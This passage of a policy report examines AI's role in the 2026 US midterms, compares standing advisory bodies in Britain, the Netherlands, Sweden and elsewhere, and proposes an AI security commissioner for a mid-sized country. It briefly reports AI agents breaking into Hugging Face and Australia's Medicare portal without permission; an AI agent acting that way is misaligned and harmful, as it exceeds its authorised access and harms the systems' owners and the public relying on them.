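Estimates of how much AI mattered to voters in the November midterms vary with the question pollsters asked. In an open-ended New York Times/Siena poll question, under 0.5% of respondents named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote, according to *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). In an October NBC News poll, 3% called AI data centres the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). But in NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters said "AI and data centers" were a crucial or major factor, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). Reason describes the exit poll question as being about data centres alone.

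These results are compatible, because a person can have several major reasons for a vote but only one main reason. Knox (2026), in *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*, reports that economic issues were voters' greatest concern.

Voters mostly sided against the data centre industry when they could vote on the issue directly. The industry lost all but one of 41 local ballot measures by Gage's count, or all but two by Reason's. Opposition to data centres had less effect on which candidates people chose. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans also opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

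PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all campaigned hard against data centres, but Democrats won almost everywhere on election night. Reason acknowledges that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't, perhaps because Republicans had turned against data centres too.

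All of this is weak evidence of how voters view AI security. Reason describes their main worry about data centres as higher electricity prices. People get an electricity bill every month and can see a data centre from the road. Voting against one doesn't show that they care whether the company inside protects its models from theft.

The election may still change security policy. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges that AI did not decide votes except in some local races and ballot measures, but expects the new Congress to pass a strong law early in 2027 requiring tests of the most powerful models. The president would have to sign it, so this is far from certain.

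Spending by political groups may have influenced politicians more than voters' concern did. Gage reports that groups focused on AI spent $72.3 million on the midterms, including $44.4 million from groups that wanted tighter control of the industry. Two of those groups opposed 11 candidates between them, and all 11 lost. Because the election was a landslide, this may only mean that the groups picked candidates who were already likely to lose, but members of Congress seeking re-election will have noticed the results.

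### From floods to AI

Healy and Malhotra could estimate the return on preparedness because they had two decades of figures for flood and storm damage. Nobody has such figures for escaped models or AI-designed pathogens, so there is no basis for claiming that a dollar spent on AI preparedness saves $15 or any other amount. Cyberattacks are a partial exception, since hospitals and companies have long records of what the attacks cost them.

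A leader can more easily put off preparing when there is no record of losses. In the hospital example, the new computers pay for themselves only if the chance of an attack is above 1% a year. AI experts' estimates differ by much more than the gap between 1% and 5%, so a leader who would rather cut taxes can find a respectable expert whose estimate justifies doing so.

Other differences from floods make the problem easier. A president can win votes by sending cheques after a storm, but the theft of a model's weights may leave no obvious victims to pay and no way to get the copies back. A leader who understands this has less reason to wait for a disaster and then offer relief. Many AI measures also cost taxpayers very little. A duty on developers to report incidents places most of the cost on companies, so research on how voters reward spending is a poor guide to how they would reward such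 a law.

Terrorism may be a closer comparison to AI-driven threats than flooding is, because it also involves deliberate attacks and intense news coverage. Healy and Malhotra mention airport security after 11 September 2001 as a case where governments clearly invested in prevention. They attribute this to the visibility of both the threat and the checks, and suggest that airline security may even have received too much attention.

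By that standard, AI is now visible enough to make governments act, but they are more likely to choose measures that voters can see, such as a new regulator or a ban on data centres. Voters pay little attention to replacing old hospital computers or agreeing in advance who may order a cloud company to shut down a machine. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect voters in 2028 to judge Congress by whether its AI laws have affected their daily lives. A law that gave investigators access to an AI agent's logs could fail that test even if it worked as intended.

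## Standing policy bodies in other fields, and what they suggest for AI

Leaders are tempted to leave climate change, floods, war and public debt for their successors to deal with. Some governments have therefore created permanent bodies to keep working on them when voters lose interest. None of these problems changes as fast as AI, but several of the bodies are old enough for researchers to have studied whether governments listen to them.

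### Britain's Climate Change Committee

The Climate Change Act 2008 commits Britain to a long-term target for greenhouse gas emissions, which since 2019 has been net zero by 2050. Because that date is too distant to worry most ministers, the Act also caps emissions over five-year periods. The process for setting and checking these caps, or carbon budgets, has four steps:

1. The Climate Change Committee, a small group of independent experts with its own staff, recommends a carbon budget about 12 years before the period begins.
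2. Ministers propose a figure to Parliament, which votes on it. If the figure differs from the advice, ministers must publish their reasons.
3. By the end of June each year, the committee reports to Parliament on progress.
4. Ministers must answer the report in Parliament, normally by 15 October.

The process keeps roughly to its timetable. The Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026) reached Parliament on 24 June. A year earlier the committee had made 43 recommendations to ministers in London, according to the UK government's *Progress in reducing emissions*. The government replied on 29 October, two weeks after the usual deadline, in its *Government response to the Climate Change Committee* (2025). In 2026 Parliament also approved the carbon budget the committee had advised for 2038 to 2042, which requires an emissions cut of about 87%, according to Zemo's *Government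 publishes response to Seventh Carbon Budget + receives approval from Parliament* (2026).

The government has no such duty to reply to AISI's advice. The best evidence of what the duty achieves comes from Dudley, Holmes and colleagues (2026), in *The policy impact of climate change advisory bodies*, and from a summary by CAST, a British research centre, *When do policymakers accept and reject policy recommendations?* (2025). The researchers sorted the government's written replies to the 700 recommendations in the committee's progress reports from 2009 to 2020 into acceptances, rejections and non-committal answers. They then used regression to see which features of a recommendation were associated with each kind of answer.

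The government replied to 592 recommendations and accepted 23% of them. It rejected 47% of the 484 on cutting emissions and 49% of the 108 on adapting to a warmer climate. The researchers report that it fully accepted only 2%, which is about 12 recommendations if they mean 2% of all 592, or about 3 if they mean 2% of those accepted.

Repeating advice seems to have helped. Ministers were nearly five times more likely to accept advice on adaptation if the committee had given it before. A temporary commission cannot repeat its advice after it closes. Ministers were also more likely to reject advice on emissions when the committee addressed it to a department without legal responsibility for climate change. Much advice on AI security would similarly go to departments without legal responsibility for AI security, for example when a body advising on AI tells a health ministry to replace old hospital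 computers.

Written acceptance is a limited measure, because a minister can accept advice and do nothing, or reject it and quietly adopt it later. The committee may also have influence that the replies don't capture. *The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2021) examined every mention of the committee in Parliament over its first decade and found that politicians from all the major parties used its work. British emissions have fallen by about half since 1990, but nobody can say how much of that is due to the committee, because coal's decline began long before it existed.

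#### The pledge to repeal the Act

Only a few MPs voted against the Climate Change Act in 2008. In October 2025 Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, promised to repeal it if her party won the next election, arguing that it raised costs and constrained ministers. Theresa May, the former Conservative Prime Minister whose government had strengthened the Act's emissions target, called the plan a catastrophic mistake. The consensus had lasted 17 years, which is long for British politics but much shorter than the Act's timetable, which runs to 2050.

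The Act was still in force in late 2026. Repealing it would take an election victory, a bill and a vote in Parliament, whereas Trump revoked Biden's AI order in an afternoon. A statute therefore gives a policy's supporters time to organise, but it cannot keep both parties in favour of the policy.

A government can weaken a standing body more easily by neglecting it than by repealing the law that created it. *Climate change advice under threat, report finds* (Research Professional News, 2018) described researchers' warnings that funding losses and slow recruitment could undermine the UK's Climate Change Committee. After Lord Deben stepped down as chair in 2023, ministers left the committee with an interim chair for about two years.

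Countries can make climate policy last without a statutory committee. ScienceBrief's *Independent expert advisory bodies facilitate ambitious climate policy responses*, a review of research, notes that Denmark relies on agreements between parties, and that scholars thought this left its advisory council with little influence. The review still concludes that advisory bodies are more effective when they are independent of short-term electoral politics.

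### The Dutch Delta Programme

A storm in 1953 flooded the south-west of the Netherlands and killed more than 1,800 people. The country spent the next four decades building dams and barriers. In 2007 the government asked a new commission to look at future risks, although there had been no new disaster. Parliament turned the commission's main ideas into law in 2011.

The Dutch government's *Delta Act water safety and fresh water supply* (2011) creates a Delta Commissioner, who presents a plan to the cabinet every year. The commissioner's term lasts up to seven years and can be followed by a second, so one person may serve under several governments. Ministers must give the commissioner any information the commissioner needs. To limit conflicts of interest, the commissioner may not do other work in water management, in government or for a company.

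The infrastructure minister sends the final plan to Parliament along with the budget that pays for it. The plan lists the measures for the next six years in as much detail as possible and outlines those for the following twelve. It also has to explain how the government took the commissioner's advice into account. This arrangement is weaker than the British one in one respect, because the commissioner works under the minister and the government can dismiss them.

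The Dutch Delta Programme gets part of its money from the Delta Fund, which also pays for the commissioner's office and can carry unspent money into the next year. The programme's *What is set down in the Delta Act* puts the fund at an average of more than €1.25 billion a year until 2037, with over 55% available for investment. That is only about a ninth of what the Netherlands spends on water.

The government reviews the whole strategy every six years. Each year, a Signal Group of scientists and statisticians advises the commissioner on whether new findings call for a change, as the Delta Programme's *The approach* explains. The group warned that sea levels might be rising faster than planners had expected, and in 2019 the minister started a research programme on the subject.

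#### Better planning, slower change

The Delta Programme seems to be good at getting different authorities to plan together. Its *Evaluation of the Delta Act* (2016) reports that an independent committee rated their cooperation as mostly "very good" and saw no need to amend the law. The evaluation covered how well people worked together, which is easier to observe than whether the country had become safer.

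Pot, de Vaan and Dewulf (2024), in *Institutions for long-term problems*, studied documents from seven Dutch municipalities and interviewed their policymakers. They found that the programme had given local officials better knowledge of climate risks and helped them write long-term strategies, but most of the projects the municipalities built dealt with present-day problems.

The most critical study is *Explaining the adaptation gap in Dutch coastal risk management through lock-in mechanisms* (De Botselier, Groen and colleagues, 2025), which draws on policy documents and interviews with 13 experts. The first six-yearly review, in 2021, made no significant change to coastal policy up to 2050, even though the strategy assumed a sea-level rise of at most one metre by 2100 and newer research allowed for more than two. De Botselier and colleagues attribute this partly to "lock-in", in which money,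 habits and expertise keep a country improving the defences it already has. The review's outcome is on record, but 13 interviews cannot prove what caused it.

The second review went further. In September 2026 the commissioner, Co Verdaas, told the government to at least double water spending from about 1% of GDP and to change how people use land in the most vulnerable areas (DutchNews' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026)). The programme did correct itself, but seven years after the research on sea levels began. An AI process on the same timetable would have reviewed its strategy in 2020 and 2026, with no review between the arrival of ChatGPT and that of Mythos.

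### Sweden's Defence Commission

Sweden tries to keep elections from disrupting defence policy by including the opposition in the planning. The Defence Commission has 11 members from all eight parties in parliament, a secretariat of six, and advisers from the armed forces and several ministries, according to The Local's *What is the Swedish Defence Commision?*. The members study the threats and try to agree on a report, which the government uses to draft its proposals to parliament. The chair and principal secretary stay in post between reports so that the commission can meet at short notice, according to the Swedish government's *The Swedish Defence Commission*.

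In 2024 the Swedish Defence Commission proposed raising defence spending to 2.6% of GDP, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *The Defense Commission releases its final report*, and parliament adopted a new defence resolution that December. The commission agreed on its main conclusions, but five members objected to particular points (Swedish Defence Commission, 2024). The same five, who were all the members from the opposition parties, dissented in part from its next report (Swedish Defence Commission, 2026). The parties can therefore keep arguing about details without reopening the whole policy after each election.

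It is hard to know how much of this agreement the commission produced. Edström and Westberg, in *Enighetens gränser* (The Limits of Unity), followed the parties' positions from Russia's war with Georgia in 2008 to its war in Ukraine, and found that they agreed more as international tension rose. Russia's actions may therefore have done more than the commission to unite Swedish politicians. If so, a cross-party AI commission would find it easiest to agree just after a frightening incident and would struggle in the quiet years, when it is most useful.

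Commission members can also agree on the wrong policy. The Local reported that an earlier Swedish defence commission proposed forces without conscripts, though the Liberals, who wanted Sweden to join NATO, partly dissented. Sweden stopped conscription in 2010, brought it back in 2017 and joined NATO in 2024. The present commission concludes that a country cannot adequately rebuild its defences once a threat has become real. Some experts think it is still moving too slowly. Several of the ten Nordic and Estonian defence commentators surveyed in Frivärld's *Shadow Defence Commission 2026* (2026) called for defence spending of at least 3.5% of GDP. Frivärld is a think tank that favours strong defence, and the sample is small.

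### Fiscal councils

About 50 countries have an independent fiscal council, a public body that checks the government's budget plans. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) also produces the official forecasts. Before a Budget, the Treasury sends the OBR its planned measures in confidence, and the OBR spends several weeks estimating their cost. On Budget day it publishes a forecast and judges whether the government is likely to meet its own borrowing rules. It is not allowed to assess alternative policies, which keeps it out of most party arguments.

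Governments tend to be too optimistic when they forecast their own budgets. Jeffrey Frankel compared official forecasts from 33 countries with what later happened in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (2011). On average, governments overestimated their budget balance by 0.2% of GDP one year ahead and by 1.5% three years ahead. Roel Beetsma, Xavier Debrun and colleagues found in *Independent Fiscal Councils* (2019) that countries with these councils made more accurate and less optimistic forecasts, and complied better with their fiscal rules. This correlation doesn't show that the councils caused the difference, because governments that create them may already care more about sound budgets.

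In September 2022 Liz Truss's government announced £45 billion of tax cuts without an OBR forecast. Investors sold British government bonds, the government's borrowing costs jumped, and the chancellor lost his job three weeks later. Parliament has since passed a law requiring an OBR assessment of any measures that large. A government that ignored AISI's advice would face no such market reaction, and might face no consequences for years, so a duty to respond in public matters more for AI than for budgets.

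Fiscal councils are also vulnerable to hostile governments. In 2010 Hungary's council criticised the budget plans of Viktor Orbán's new government. The government then removed the council's funding and staff and replaced it with a weaker body.

### The closure of the Office of Technology Assessment

The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was probably more like a standing AI adviser than any other government body that has been closed. Congress founded it in 1972 so that legislators would not have to rely on the executive branch or lobbyists for advice on technology. Congressional committees asked for studies, and a board of six Democrats and six Republicans decided which to approve. Staff then worked with a panel of outside experts and interested groups, sent drafts to reviewers and set out policy options without choosing between them. The OTA produced about 750 publications, including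 studies of the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

Republicans won control of Congress in November 1994 after promising to shrink government, and they started with Congress's own budget. The OTA cost about $22 million a year. Critics said its studies often took too long to influence a vote and that other bodies did similar work. Some Republicans also remembered its sceptical reports on President Reagan's missile defence programme. Members of both parties tried to save the office, but Congress stopped funding it and it closed in September 1995.

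The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had a statute, a board divided equally between the parties and a good reputation among scientists. Congress has never repealed the statute, so it could revive the OTA by funding it. But the OTA had no protected funding and nobody had a legal duty to answer its reports, so the government missed no deadline and broke no rule when the office closed. By contrast, a British government that stopped funding the Climate Change Committee would soon have to explain to Parliament, and perhaps to a court, why the annual report had not arrived.

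Congress has since rebuilt some of what it lost. GAO, which published the November 2026 assessment of AI and cybersecurity, began doing technology assessments in 2002, after a seven-year gap during which the internet became part of daily life. It set up a larger science team in 2019.

### What Japan and South Korea already require

Two countries have written a permanent AI policy process into law.

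| | Japan's AI Promotion Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Fully in force | September 2025 | January 2026 |
| What the government must prepare | A national AI plan | A national AI plan |
| When it must revise the plan | No fixed interval | Every three years |
| Who is responsible | A headquarters of all ministers under the Prime Minister drafts it, and the Cabinet adopts it | The science minister drafts it, and a committee under the President approves it |
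| Duties on developers | Cooperate with government policy, with no penalties | For the largest models, assess and reduce risks and monitor safety incidents |
| Security | Treats AI as important to national security and mentions criminal misuse | Covers safety, but exempts AI used only for defence or national security |

Japan assigns responsibility for AI most clearly, because every minister belongs to the headquarters. But that makes the headquarters more or less the Cabinet, so a duty to respond to its advice would mean little. The Act also requires the government to study cases in which misuse of AI harms people's rights, and to advise companies on the results. Its main purpose is to promote AI, and the government of the day decides when to produce the next plan.

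South Korea's law comes closer to a standing policy process. It provides a legal basis for a safety institute, and if the President's committee recommends that a public body improve its rules, the body must draw up a plan to do so. The law also has unusually broad support. The National Assembly passed it by 260 votes to 1 in December 2024, and it took effect on schedule under a president from a different party, who relaunched the committee under a new name. But the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is trivial for a frontier developer.

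Neither law requires the government to plan for an AI emergency, rehearse one or decide in advance who may order a shutdown. Either country could add those tasks to its national plan without new legislation. South Korea's ministers must revise their plan at least every three years. They can revise it sooner, but the law specifies no event that would require them to.

### Would a standing AI process be worth having?

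A good reason to have a standing policy body is that it can preserve what officials learn. Much of what they learned from AI incidents in 2026 exists only in their memories and inboxes, and a reorganisation like Britain's in July 2026 can scatter the people who remember it. Sweden's secretariat shows that maintaining a policy between reports takes only a few people. Permanent staff can also train together for emergencies, unlike a panel that first meets after an incident.

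A timetable is useful because it requires somebody to check the plan even in a year when no AI agent makes the news, and requires ministers to respond even when they would rather not discuss it. But Dudley and colleagues' results suggest that if an AI body did as well as the Climate Change Committee, ministers would accept less than a quarter of its advice the first time, and usually only in part.

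The OTA's long studies and the Dutch reviews support the objection that permanent bodies are slow, whereas Australia's rapid review took less than seven weeks without a standing body. A yearly cycle would be too slow as the only means of responding to AI. But a permanent staff could start a short review the day after an incident, while a temporary team would first need terms of reference, members and security clearances. Starting early may not change policy, however. The Dutch Signal Group spotted the problem with sea levels in good time, yet the strategy barely changed in 2021. An early review therefore needs a deadline for a decision, or it will lead only to more research.

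Capture is harder to guard against. Most people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them or belong to a small circle that worries about the models professionally, and each group could push the body towards its own view. Barring the head from other jobs in the field, as the Dutch do, removes the most obvious conflicts of interest. Publishing disagreements, as the Swedes do, makes it harder for one group to present its opinion as a consensus. Neither measure would reveal a false belief that all the experts share.

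Some critics fear that a new body would duplicate existing ones, and in Britain they have a strong case. The country already has AISI, the NCSC, an AI Taskforce, a Cabinet committee and an active Commons inquiry. A sixth body with vague duties would probably make it even less clear who is responsible. If Britain wanted a standing process, it would do better to give its existing bodies a legal timetable and a duty to respond, and to merge any that overlap. A country with fewer AI bodies has more reason to create one.

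The complaint about democratic control persuaded the Conservatives to turn against the Climate Change Act. Unelected experts should not decide whether a country accepts a higher risk in return for cheaper medicine or faster growth, and none of the bodies described here has that power. They advise, forecast or draft, and elected politicians decide. The Climate Change Act goes further than the other arrangements because it also sets a binding target decades ahead, and Badenoch objected to the target far more than to the yearly report. An AI process could do without such a target, which would be hard to define anyway because loss of control has no unit of measurement comparable to a tonne of carbon dioxide.

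Supporters of standing bodies seldom mention that such a body can also reassure people who ought to be worried, as Britain's admired risk assessment did before COVID-19. It would help to judge the AI body by tests it can fail, such as how many hours it takes to reach a developer's on-call engineer on a Sunday.

### A design for a mid-sized country

The design below is for a country of 25 million people with a competent cyber agency and a small AI testing institute, but no frontier AI developer. Australia is close to this description. The design uses the parts of the older bodies that seem to have worked, with much shorter intervals.

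| Part | Design | Closest model |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | An AI security commissioner in the Prime Minister's department, with a six-year term and a right to information from ministries | Delta Commissioner |
| Advisers | Nine experts, at most three of them with recent ties to AI developers, and a panel of MPs from all the main parties with security clearance | Climate Change Committee and Defence Commission |
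| Review interval | A threat update every three months, a plan every year with the budget, and a review of the law every three years | Delta Programme |
| Early review | Starts within 48 hours of a listed event and ends with a decision within 14 days | Signal Group |
| Duty to respond | Ministers accept or reject each recommendation in writing within 60 days, or seven days if it is urgent | Climate Change Act |
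| Budget | $20 million a year from a five-year fund that keeps unspent money | Delta Fund |

Four events would start an early review: a model completing a kind of attack that no earlier model could; an AI agent entering the computers of a government or essential service in any country without permission; the theft of a frontier model's weights; and a foreign government's decision to cut off access to models or test results. Officials could add other events, but they could not use an upcoming election as a reason to ignore any of these four.

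The cyber agency and the emergency services, not the commissioner, would run the response to an attack under the country's ordinary crisis rules. The commissioner's job would be to make sure that those rules name a lead agency, that officials have practised using them, and that a warning from a developer reaches the right person. Ministers could keep a reply secret on security grounds, but they would have to show it to the cross-party panel.

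About $8 million of the budget would pay for 40 staff, at $200,000 each including offices and equipment. Another $6 million would go to extra tests by the existing institute, $3 million to two national exercises a year, and $2 million to outside research and evaluation. The last $1 million would keep 50 outside experts available for ten days each at $2,000 a day. The total is 80 cents per person. The budget would not cover replacing old hospital computers. That work should stay in the health budget, where it is much larger and easier to audit.

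A future government could still abolish these arrangements by passing a law. Between elections, the five-year fund would protect them from the kind of quiet budget cut that ended the OTA, though a determined parliament could take the money back.

### How it would have handled the Medicare intrusion

If Australia had been using this system, OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 would have met the condition for an early review. The table compares what happened over the following weeks with what the system would have required.

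| Date in 2026 | What happened | Under the design |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI discloses that its agents broke into Hugging Face | Early review begins, and the commissioner asks developers to search their records for access to Australian systems |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI has documented the June intrusion into the Medicare portal | OpenAI has a specific request to answer |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox for security tip-offs | A duty officer takes the report and tells the Prime Minister's office the same day |
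| 19 September | By this date, the Prime Minister's office knows | Ministers have had the facts for at least nine days |

If OpenAI had answered the July request within three days of documenting the intrusion, the Prime Minister's office would have known by 15 August, 35 days earlier than it did. That is the optimistic case, because the company would have had no legal duty to answer. If it had still waited until 10 September, the design would have saved only the nine days the message spent inside the government. Most of the possible gain therefore depends on a reporting law, which a commissioner could only recommend.

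The design would also have started four reviews in six months that year: for Mythos in April, Hugging Face in July, and AISI's testing accident and Washington's restrictions on access in September. Forty people could manage that many, but with a fifth or sixth, ministers might have begun signing off reviews routinely without reading them. The commissioner would need permission to combine reviews.

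The intrusion happened on 19 June, before the July review could have begun. The April review might have told departments to check their public websites for flaws that a model like Mythos could find. Services Australia would then have had about two months to find and fix this one.
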